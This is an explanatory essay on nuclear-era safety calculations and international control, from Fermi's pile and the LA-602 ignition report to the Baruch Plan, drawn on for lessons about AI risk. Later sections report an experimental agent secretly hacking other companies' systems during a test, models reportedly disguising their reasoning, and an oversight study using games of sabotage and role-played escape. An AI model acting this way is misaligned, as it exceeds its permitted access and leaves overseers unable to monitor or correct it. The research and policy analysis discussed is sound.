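A man with an axe can help only if the power grows slowly enough for him to act. In a graphite pile, a neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. With *k* at 1.0006, the power doubles after ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155 generations, which would take 1.2 seconds if every neutron came out at the moment of fission.

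Fission fragments release about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 late, after about 13 seconds on average. These delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation from about 0.001 seconds to 0.0065 × 13 + 0.9935 × 0.001 ≈ 0.085 seconds. The table shows how this affects the Chicago pile's rise from half a watt to 200 watts, the highest power at which it ever ran.

| | Average generation | Power doubles in | From half a watt to 200 watts |
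| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If no neutrons were delayed | 0.001 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| With delayed neutrons | 0.085 seconds | 98 seconds | 14 minutes |

This simple average somewhat overstates the time. A fuller calculation gives a doubling time of a little over a minute, which is still long enough for someone to push in a rod. Growth is slow only while the reaction depends on the delayed neutrons. If *k* rises above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons (those released at once) can sustain the reaction alone. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a Los Alamos report, explains that the power then doubles in a small fraction of a second and the reaction becomes explosive. In Fermi's pile, *k* exceeded 1 by less than a tenth of that amount.

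The delayed neutrons were a lucky natural property of uranium. Without them, the pile would have needed automatic controls much faster than a person. Physicists in Washington had discovered the delayed neutrons early in 1939, so Fermi's team knew how much time they would have to respond.

People foresaw a runaway reactor in 1939, counting from the warning in *Nature*. The controls were in use when the first reactor started in 1942, and the large reactors that followed also had them from the start, so the lag between the first reactor and its controls was 0 years.

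### Spare capacity at Hanford and two deaths at Los Alamos

According to OSTI's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, Fermi hoped that the pile would answer design questions about the full-size reactors that were to make plutonium. But the pile couldn't reveal a problem that appears only at high power. In September 1944 operators started the first full-size reactor, at Hanford in Washington State. Within hours its power fell, and then the reaction stopped. The next day the reactor recovered, then lost power and stopped again.

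The cause was xenon-135, a gas that builds up over several hours from the decay of fission products and absorbs neutrons far more readily than cadmium does. The Chicago pile had made too little of it for anyone to notice. The physicists' design called for about 1,500 tubes of uranium, but engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, had added 504 more in case of unexpected problems. Some physicists thought this a waste of time. Loading the extra tubes raised *k* enough to offset the effect of the xenon.

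The xenon made the reactor stop, so the extra tubes saved the schedule rather than lives. They are still a good example of how spare capacity can help with a problem nobody has identified. DuPont's engineers didn't know about xenon, only that new plants tend to behave differently from their designs.

Some members of the same scientific community were much less careful at Los Alamos. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, broke the safety rules by working alone at night. He was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to reflect neutrons back into it when he dropped a brick onto the ball. He died of radiation sickness 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same ball. He was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over it, using a screwdriver to keep the gap open instead of the spacers that would have stopped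 the beryllium from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

There was less room for error than in Chicago because only about 0.2 per cent of plutonium's neutrons are delayed, and in a solid lump of metal a generation lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second. Slotin pulled the beryllium away at once, but the heat had already ended the burst by making the metal expand and lose more neutrons. Los Alamos then stopped doing such work by hand and did it by remote control from a safe distance.

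Daghlian and Slotin died even though spacers and rules against working alone already existed and Slotin knew the danger as well as anyone. The safeguards were not yet in general use.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942, five months before the pile started, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. The group also considered using a fission bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which was the starting point of the hydrogen bomb. Teller then asked what would happen to the air. Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy when they fuse. If the bomb's heat fused some of these nuclei, and the energy they released fused their neighbours, the reaction might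 spread around the world.

Bethe described the episode in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer thought a runaway reaction was "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Compton, his superior. While he was away, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to overcome their electrical repulsion, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer too when he got back. At Los Alamos, Teller later had Konopinski go through the problem in much more detail.

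The version that survives is a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, known by its number, LA-602. It compares two rates. Hot nitrogen nuclei gain energy from fusion. They also lose it by colliding with electrons, which give off X-rays when a nucleus deflects them. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that their energy escapes and can't heat the next layer. The reaction can only spread if the gains exceed the losses, so the report calculates a safety factor:

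safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

A factor above 1 means that the hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it. Where the three physicists were unsure, they assumed the worst, for instance that any two nitrogen nuclei energetic enough to touch would fuse and release a large amount of energy. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The factor falls as the air gets hotter, though, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. The abstract, as Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reproduces it, calls this the "only disquieting feature".

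A bomb could not have got the air that hot. The energy from fusion travels outwards on fast helium nuclei, which go about 57 metres in air before they stop, so a smaller ball of hot air would lose most of its energy to its surroundings. Heating a ball of that size to the worst temperature would take all the energy from the fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of material. The first bomb test fissioned about one kilogram. The report also reckoned that at most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy would heat the air in the required way, which makes the first bomb something like a hundred million times too small. And in a large enough ball, the electrons would lose still more energy by passing it to X-rays they met on the way out. (This is a form of the Compton effect, for which Arthur Compton had won his Nobel Prize.)

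LA-602 therefore contains two arguments, one about energy loss, with a margin of at least 1.6, and one about the size of the bomb, with an enormous margin. Its conclusion still mentions a "distant possibility" that air might burn in some less simple way, and calls further work on the subject "highly desirable".

The report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945. Writers often get this date wrong. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, for example, puts the report six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but nobody has published it, so it's hard to know how much of the 1946 argument existed before Trinity. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier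 conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time and had a motive to make it sound safe by comparison.

Later work supports the conclusion. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to set off a spreading reaction. They found that a reaction in the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

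People foresaw the danger of a runaway reaction in July 1942 and had a first answer within weeks. The only project able to explode a bomb relied on that answer from then on, so the tool dates from 1942, three years before the first bomb test (a lag of −3 years). If only a full written analysis that others could check counts as the tool, it dates from 1946, one year after the test (a lag of +1 year).

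### Three in a million

LA-602 gives no probability. The famous figure of three in a million comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote in 1959 after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Compton says he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the earth had proved to be more than about three in a million. Buck adds that the figures came out "slightly less". So three in a million was the risk above which Compton would have stopped. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same interpretation.

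Later writers have reported the limit as a calculated result and changed the number. Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), gives a third version and calls the story apocryphal.

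| Version | What the number means | Chances in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buck's article, 1959 | The limit above which Compton would stop | 3 |
| Horgan; The Guardian | The calculated risk | slightly less than 0.33 |
| Engels and colleagues | The calculated risk | less than 30 |
| Bethe's reply, 1976 | The actual risk | 0 |

The largest figure is ninety times the smallest non-zero one. After Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the story in 1975, Bethe wrote in reply that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities". Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. That makes it very doubtful that anyone worked out a probability at all. It would also be an odd coincidence if an energy balance had produced a chance just under the limit Compton had chosen.

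The limit is more interesting than the supposed result because, if Buck reported it correctly, the head of a major wartime laboratory had in mind a level of risk at which he would give up the bomb, even though Germany was thought to be building one. Buck quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk.

### Was the check good enough?

Ord credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously, since other teams might have dismissed it. But he thinks they checked it under poor conditions. Secrecy ruled out external review. The scientists wanted the bomb for their country, which made them vulnerable to motivated reasoning. And a handful of people in one country decided for everyone else that the checking had been thorough enough. He suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to make the best case against going ahead, and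 had other physicists analyse the problem independently.

*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* is more favourable. It describes some of the best physicists of their generation reviewing each other's work during the war, calls this admirable, and says AI developers should do at least as well.

A letter from 1946 gives Ord some support. Before the first underwater bomb test, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, worried that the explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Outsiders like him could object only after the first bomb test had taken place.

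Ord's main evidence that such calculations can go wrong is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, which fuses easily. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, but fast neutrons break it up too, producing tritium and another neutron. They expected a yield of about 5 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* quotes a member of Congress's atomic energy committee who said at the time that one might almost call the test "out of control".

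The Los Alamos designers had spent far longer on the Bravo calculation than anyone had spent in 1942 on whether a bomb could ignite the air, and they knew more about fusion. Ord thinks a calculation on which the world depends should have a less than 1 per cent chance of a major error, and the Bravo error makes him doubt that the 1942 work met that standard.

The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could have missed a reaction, as Bravo's designers did, but their calculation had some protection against that mistake. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate yield estimate they could get, so they could have erred in either direction. The physicists studying the atmosphere deliberately exaggerated the danger, which left some margin for an overlooked reaction. The margin differed between the two arguments in LA-602. If an overlooked reaction had tripled the energy gained, as lithium-7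 tripled Bravo's yield, the worst-case safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.5, and the energy-loss argument would have failed at the worst-case temperature. The argument from the bomb's size would still have held easily.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of doubt into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion really gives the risk *if its argument is sound*, written P(X | A). The risk that matters is

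P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, compared with about one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound. The total is about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

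One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, with proper scrutiny, journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They divide the possible flaws into a wrong theory, a wrong model and a wrong calculation. The error at Castle Bravo was in the model, because the designers understood the general physics but left out a reaction. Ord and colleagues also discuss a particle collider on Long Island that ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the reasoning of its safety report. The report had argued that if such collisions were dangerous, cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth or the Moon. But if they had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to see it. When Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected for this, they still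 found that the risk was tiny.

The formula can be applied to Trinity with invented but plausible numbers. If the physicists' argument is sound, ignition is impossible, so the first term is zero. With a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the most that Ord would accept, the total stays under Compton's limit of three in a million only if the chance of ignition given a flaw is below about 1 in 3,300. If there are two independent arguments, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, both fail one time in 10,000, and the chance of ignition in that case could be as high as 3 per cent without exceeding the limit. A second team is therefore worth having, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller supplied both arguments in LA-602 themselves, partly from the same data, so the two were not fully independent.

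Ord and colleagues answer the objection that the formula forbids everything because no argument is certain. They point out that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that not dropping it is just as likely to do so. The correction also hardly matters for risks that are already large. Allowing for a flaw in the argument might raise an estimate from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent, which would not change anyone's decision.

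### Fermi's pile and self-improving AI

In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, compared an AI system that improves itself to the Chicago pile. Physicists needed years to build the pile, but once it was running, its reactions happened on a nuclear timescale. In the same way, slow progress in AI research wouldn't imply that a finished system would change slowly. He also applied *k* to self-improvement. If each improvement an AI system makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, but at 1.0006 it keeps going. The sum used for the neutrons gives about 1,700 improvements in total in the first case and no limit in the second, although the two systems would look almost the same to their builders.

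The warning about thresholds is a good one, but the analogy doesn't extend to what made the pile safe. Fermi could measure *k* while it was still below 1 because he knew that the neutron count would follow 1/(1 − *k*). Nobody has a comparable law for AI research. A company could estimate how much its models speed up the next round of improvements, but without such a law it couldn't tell from a few estimates where the threshold lies. AI also has no exact counterpart to delayed neutrons. Training runs and chip deliveries slow progress for now, but an AI system might learn to make progress with less of either. Amodei's proposed speed limits on AI that improves AI would have to create, through legislation, the kind of delay that occurred naturally in uranium.

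Testing can also go wrong before any threshold is near. In July 2026, Democracy Now! reported OpenAI's disclosure that an experimental agent had secretly hacked into several other companies' systems during a test that was meant to be controlled.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to follow the example of the physicists who calculated, before the first bomb test, whether it could ignite the atmosphere. In May 2025 he told The Guardian that companies building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, should first calculate the probability of losing control of it, and not just say "we feel good about it". He and his students call this probability the Compton constant. He argued that if several companies arrived at similar figures, governments would have the political will to agree on safety rules. He put the chance that a highly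 advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 per cent.

Engels and colleagues show how one might begin to estimate how well weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini", and scored each model in each role on the Elo scale used in chess. A player 400 points weaker than its opponent on that scale wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. They then fitted lines relating skill in each role to a model's general ability, and based their estimates of oversight on those lines. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each system, once trusted, oversees a slightly stronger one.

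With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded in 51.7 per cent of cases in a debate game, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0 per cent in spotting sabotaged code and 9.4 per cent in a role-played escape. The debate result is close to the 50 per cent that a judge would get by guessing at random. In the other three games, oversight failed around 90 per cent of the time, which is close to Tegmark's figure. The paper doesn't treat these results as an estimate of the real risk, and says that such an estimate would need more realistic tests.

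It also points out that humanity might have to run the risk repeatedly. If each new generation of systems brings a probability *p* of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one generation a year and *p* at 10 per cent, that chance falls to half after about 6.6 years. At 1 per cent, it takes about 69 years.

### Calculating without a theory

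The 1942 calculation worked because the physicists already had a theory of how nuclei behave. They could list the reactions that nitrogen might undergo, put a ceiling on the energy from each, and exaggerate every uncertain number, and the answer still came out safe. The same method gives nothing useful for superintelligence, because we have no complete list of the ways such a system might escape control and no known ceiling on how well it could carry them out. Assuming the worst wherever we are unsure would give a probability of losing control near 100 per cent, whether or not the system was dangerous.

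For weaker AI systems, we can make an argument closer to the one from the bomb's size. If a model can't do something that every plausible escape requires, it can't escape, whatever it is trying to do. But this argument weakens as models improve, and it depends on tests that show what a model can really do.

Engels and colleagues extend a fitted line, which is closer to Fermi's neutron counts than to LA-602, but Fermi had a theory that predicted the shape of his curve. Their lines are based on simplified games in which researchers told models to act as adversaries. Engels and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. AI models may also distort the measurements, which a pile could not do, since some of the strongest models reportedly already disguise their reasoning.

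*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch in 1986 without large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers often have to make decisions with only imprecise and disputed expert judgements. That is a reasonable defence of using rough probabilities such as the Compton constant, but experts disagree far too much for these to be called calculations. Engels and colleagues cite estimates of the probability of losing control that range from negligible, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 10–20 per cent from Amodei, and higher still from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

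It might be more useful for a regulator to set a maximum acceptable risk than to ask a company for a risk estimate. The regulator could then ask the company to argue that its system's risk is below that limit, and outside reviewers could look for flaws in the argument instead of bargaining over a percentage. If the limit were anywhere near Compton's, the disagreement among experts would matter much less. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that in September 2026 AI researchers publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade. Even a 1 per cent chance would be more than 3,000 times the risk at which Compton said he would have stopped.

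## Proposals for international control of atomic energy, 1944–1949

A regulator can limit risk only within its own country, and a country that holds back alone may let a rival go first. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr saw this difficulty with the atomic bomb more than a year before anyone had one. He had cooperated with Leo Szilard's secrecy pact in 1939 without expecting it to work. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating over the control of atomic energy.

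### Warnings before Hiroshima

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace what became of this idea, looking for lessons for AI and other new technologies. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, Bohr warned of an arms race and asked for a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". He didn't explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. Bohr left their meeting thinking he had made an impression, because Roosevelt disliked disagreeing with people to their faces. Roosevelt mostly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, and Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Yet Soviet spies had already reported a good deal about the project, so telling Stalin that it existed would have given away little.

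Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, reached a similar view inside the government. In September 1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that only international agreements could provide security after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, forty-nine months after the first American test.

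Scientists at the Chicago laboratory issued two further warnings. A committee under Zay Jeffries, an engineer from General Electric, called in November 1944 for an international body with police powers over nuclear technology. In June 1945 another committee, under the émigré physicist James Franck, asked the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan. The committee argued that a country that had used such a weapon without warning would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished.

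Franck's committee also suggested two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country had enough for a bomb programme, but this would also rule out nuclear power. Or it could allow unlimited mining and track every pound of uranium, which would require much more trust.

Few officials could work on international control while the bomb was secret, and those who did were busy with the war. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, proposed an agreement under which the Soviet Union would not develop atomic weapons, and in return the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its bombs. He offered no way of checking either promise. By January 1946 the great powers had agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a proposal to bring to it.

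### Why inspection was not enough

Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the job of planning international control to a committee under Dean Acheson, which passed it to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of a public power corporation, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer was its physicist, and the others were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, describes how the consultants first tried to make inspection work, then agreed unanimously that inspection alone could not work.

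Atomic energy was difficult to control because bomb and power programmes use mostly the same mines and plants. A reactor that generates power from natural uranium also makes plutonium. If countries may run such reactors as long as they don't divert the plutonium, inspectors have to work out what the operators intend. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts. Talented scientists wouldn't want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and might not recognize a factory that used a new process. As long as each country suspected the others of cheating, it also had a reason to cheat first.

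### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

The consultants proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own and run the dangerous part of the industry. They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and making a weapon from either.

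| Activity | Classed as | Who could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Safe with some supervision | Countries and companies, under licence |
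| Running small research reactors | Safe | Countries and companies, under licence |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Anyone |

The scheme was possible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Even thorium needs uranium to get started, so whoever controlled uranium would control every later step. The consultants wanted the Authority to control no more than it had to. They warned, in a chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that a total monopoly would disrupt so much industry that international control might become unattainable.

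If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must follow the ore to learn whether it supplies a weapons programme. But any mine outside the Authority's control is a violation if only the Authority may own and operate mines, whatever the mine is said to be for. The consultants called this a "red light". They thought a secret programme would need so many illegal steps, from the mine to the bomb, that other countries could hardly miss all of them.

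A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants doubted that guards could prevent this, so they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world in a "strategic balance". If one country seized its share, the others could take over theirs and would not be at a disadvantage.

That arrangement would have shortened the warning time. In his speech presenting the American plan to the United Nations, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the financier Bernard Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a plant might need twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plants meant to reassure each country would therefore also have brought every country closer to a bomb. The Authority could have given a clear alarm, but other governments would have had a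 year at most to act on it.

The weakest technical point was denaturing, which meant mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element so that it would run a reactor but not explode. Chemists could not easily remove the added isotope. The consultants admitted that a determined country might get around denaturing, and estimated that material from a licensed power reactor could yield a few weapons after two or three years. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on it misguided. Their criticism is fair for plutonium, because a bomb can work even with heavily contaminated plutonium. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 is more useful, and most power reactors still run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, though a country with an enrichment plant can undo the dilution.

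The plan would have come into force in stages, beginning with a worldwide survey and control of uranium. The Americans would share theoretical knowledge early and hand over plants later. Acheson's committee thought the early sharing might save a capable rival up to one year out of five. The consultants left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and reassured American readers that the country would still have its plants if the plan collapsed partway.

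### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Baruch to present the plan because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with his own proposal five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases them, and runs them | The Authority has "dominion", but private firms may mine | Countries keep them |
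| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they make | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at an unspecified stage | Production stops, and the bombs go, once controls are working | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishing violators | Other countries respond to the alarm | Swift and certain punishment, which no country can veto | Each country applies its own law, and the veto stays |

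Baruch put most of his effort into stopping treaty violators from using the veto, which allowed any of the five great powers to block action by the United Nations Security Council. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake, because the only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and countries don't need a vote to go to war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch oversold the issue to the American public and then couldn't compromise on it. But the veto still had value to the Soviet Union, which expected America's allies to outvote it in every smaller dispute, for example over access to a factory.

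OSTI's *international control* reports that Gromyko proposed banning the bomb and would consider measures to enforce the ban only after it was in effect. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled home that the proposal was "thoroughly disingenuous" and obscured the basic issue, which was inspection.

The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist in the Soviet delegation, complained that his side appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but he placed them under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

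The Commission voted for Baruch's proposals at the end of December, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Wilson Center's account makes clear that it was in the Commission.) The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. When Gromyko presented a more detailed control plan in June 1947, Time described it as "cut from old cloth". The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

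### Who supported control, and what they knew

Zaidi and Dafoe are impressed that the proposals got as far as they did. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world and officially proposed to give it up. A frightening technology and a recent war had made officials willing to consider ideas they would normally have dismissed. But the support was shallow. Some backed the plan because voters liked it, or because they could blame the Soviet Union if it failed. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, signed the letter recommending the consultants' report two months after telling Congress that without an enforceable agreement America must have "the best, the biggest and the most" atomic weapons. Stimson changed his mind several times in nine months about what to ask of Stalin in return for cooperation.

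Secrecy made the debate worse. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman believed him. Groves based his estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, which he couldn't mention. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected a much shorter monopoly, but Groves's restrictions on who could discuss which subjects kept them from arguing the point. American officers who drew up a war plan in January 1946 assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. American negotiators therefore greatly overestimated how long they could wait, and few of them knew what they were offering to give up.

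The scientists were most effective at drafting a plan. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants how a bomb works and wrote much of the report. He and his colleagues had little influence on what happened next. The diplomat George Kennan found them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". They didn't expect Truman to appoint Baruch and had no effective response when he did. They also spent much of 1946 lobbying for civilian control of atomic energy at home, which left less time for the international question.

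Public opinion both helped and hindered the case for international control. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, but 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. News of Soviet spies the following February turned people against cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of control should build public support, learn some politics and expect their allies to change sides. These suggestions are sensible, but Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they come from one episode, and that a single shock could have changed its outcome.

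### Why the talks failed

The simplest explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that its terms were bad for the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game. The Soviet Union's two cards were America's ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range aircraft and bases around the world. Baruch wanted the Soviets to show their cards first, and the Americans would then decide whether to keep playing.

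If the United States had withdrawn from the plan after the uranium survey, it would have kept its arsenal and learned where the Soviet mines were. The Soviet Union would have gained some theory, worth perhaps a year of work. Even a completed plan would have preserved part of the American lead. The Authority could have given both countries equal plants, but only the Americans would have had engineers who had already built a bomb, and they could have built more faster if the plan had collapsed. Rules that treat both sides equally from now on still favour the side that is already ahead, so the plan could look generous in Washington and like a trap in Moscow.

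Most of this was already in the consultants' plan, which put the uranium survey first and dealt with the American bombs last. Without Baruch's changes, the plan would have been more polite and might have avoided the quarrel over the veto, but the United States would still have been asking the Soviet Union to take the first serious risk.

Better terms would probably not have persuaded Stalin. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and not only out of habit. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and inspections would have revealed targets. Inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have endangered the Soviets, and anything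 less would have left the Americans exposed to a secret programme. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman regard this trade-off as a general obstacle to arms control, and Zaidi and Dafoe think it was a serious one here.

Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team preferred no deal to one with real concessions, and the United States kept making bombs throughout the talks. But the Soviets were also negotiating for propaganda, which makes it harder to blame the failure of the talks on American insincerity. Because neither side made an offer it expected the other to accept, the talks are poor evidence about what a serious offer would have achieved.

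Timing may have mattered more than either side's tactics. Only Bohr approached Roosevelt and Churchill well before Stalin started his crash programme. Had Roosevelt followed his advice, Stalin would at least have heard about the bomb from an ally as well as from spies. But Bohr had no mechanism for control to offer, and Stalin disliked inspectors even before Hiroshima. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that draws lessons for AI, concludes that a few small changes to history could have avoided much of the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have taken large ones, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or an American public willing to accept Soviet expansion. Their view is more convincing, since Stalin's decision alone was enough to defeat any plan, and the mistrust over inspection would have remained under most of his possible successors.

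### The agency and treaty that came instead

Governments later settled for something close to what the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes nuclear power and inspects civilian plants, but countries own the plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them and promised to work towards disarmament, while the others gave up the right to build them and accepted the agency's inspections. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts these safeguards as part of the Baruch Plan's legacy. They did not stop Iraq from running a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, or North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, so the consultants were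 probably too pessimistic about inspection.

Bohr described the danger of an arms race in July 1944, a year before the first bomb exploded. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report set out a plan for international control in March 1946, but no country ever used it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready in 1968 and came into force in 1970. If it counts as the tool for control, the lag after the first explosion was 25 years.

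Proposals for an AI version of the agency face several objections. The agency's inspectors mainly count nuclear material, a method that would be hard to apply to AI models because they can be copied in minutes. Private companies build most AI and many industries already use it, so controls would disrupt far more of the economy than nuclear controls did. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a country can retaliate after any attack, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. AI has no obvious point at which further gains stop being useful. A lag of 25 years would also be far too long for AI.

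### Treaty proposals for AI

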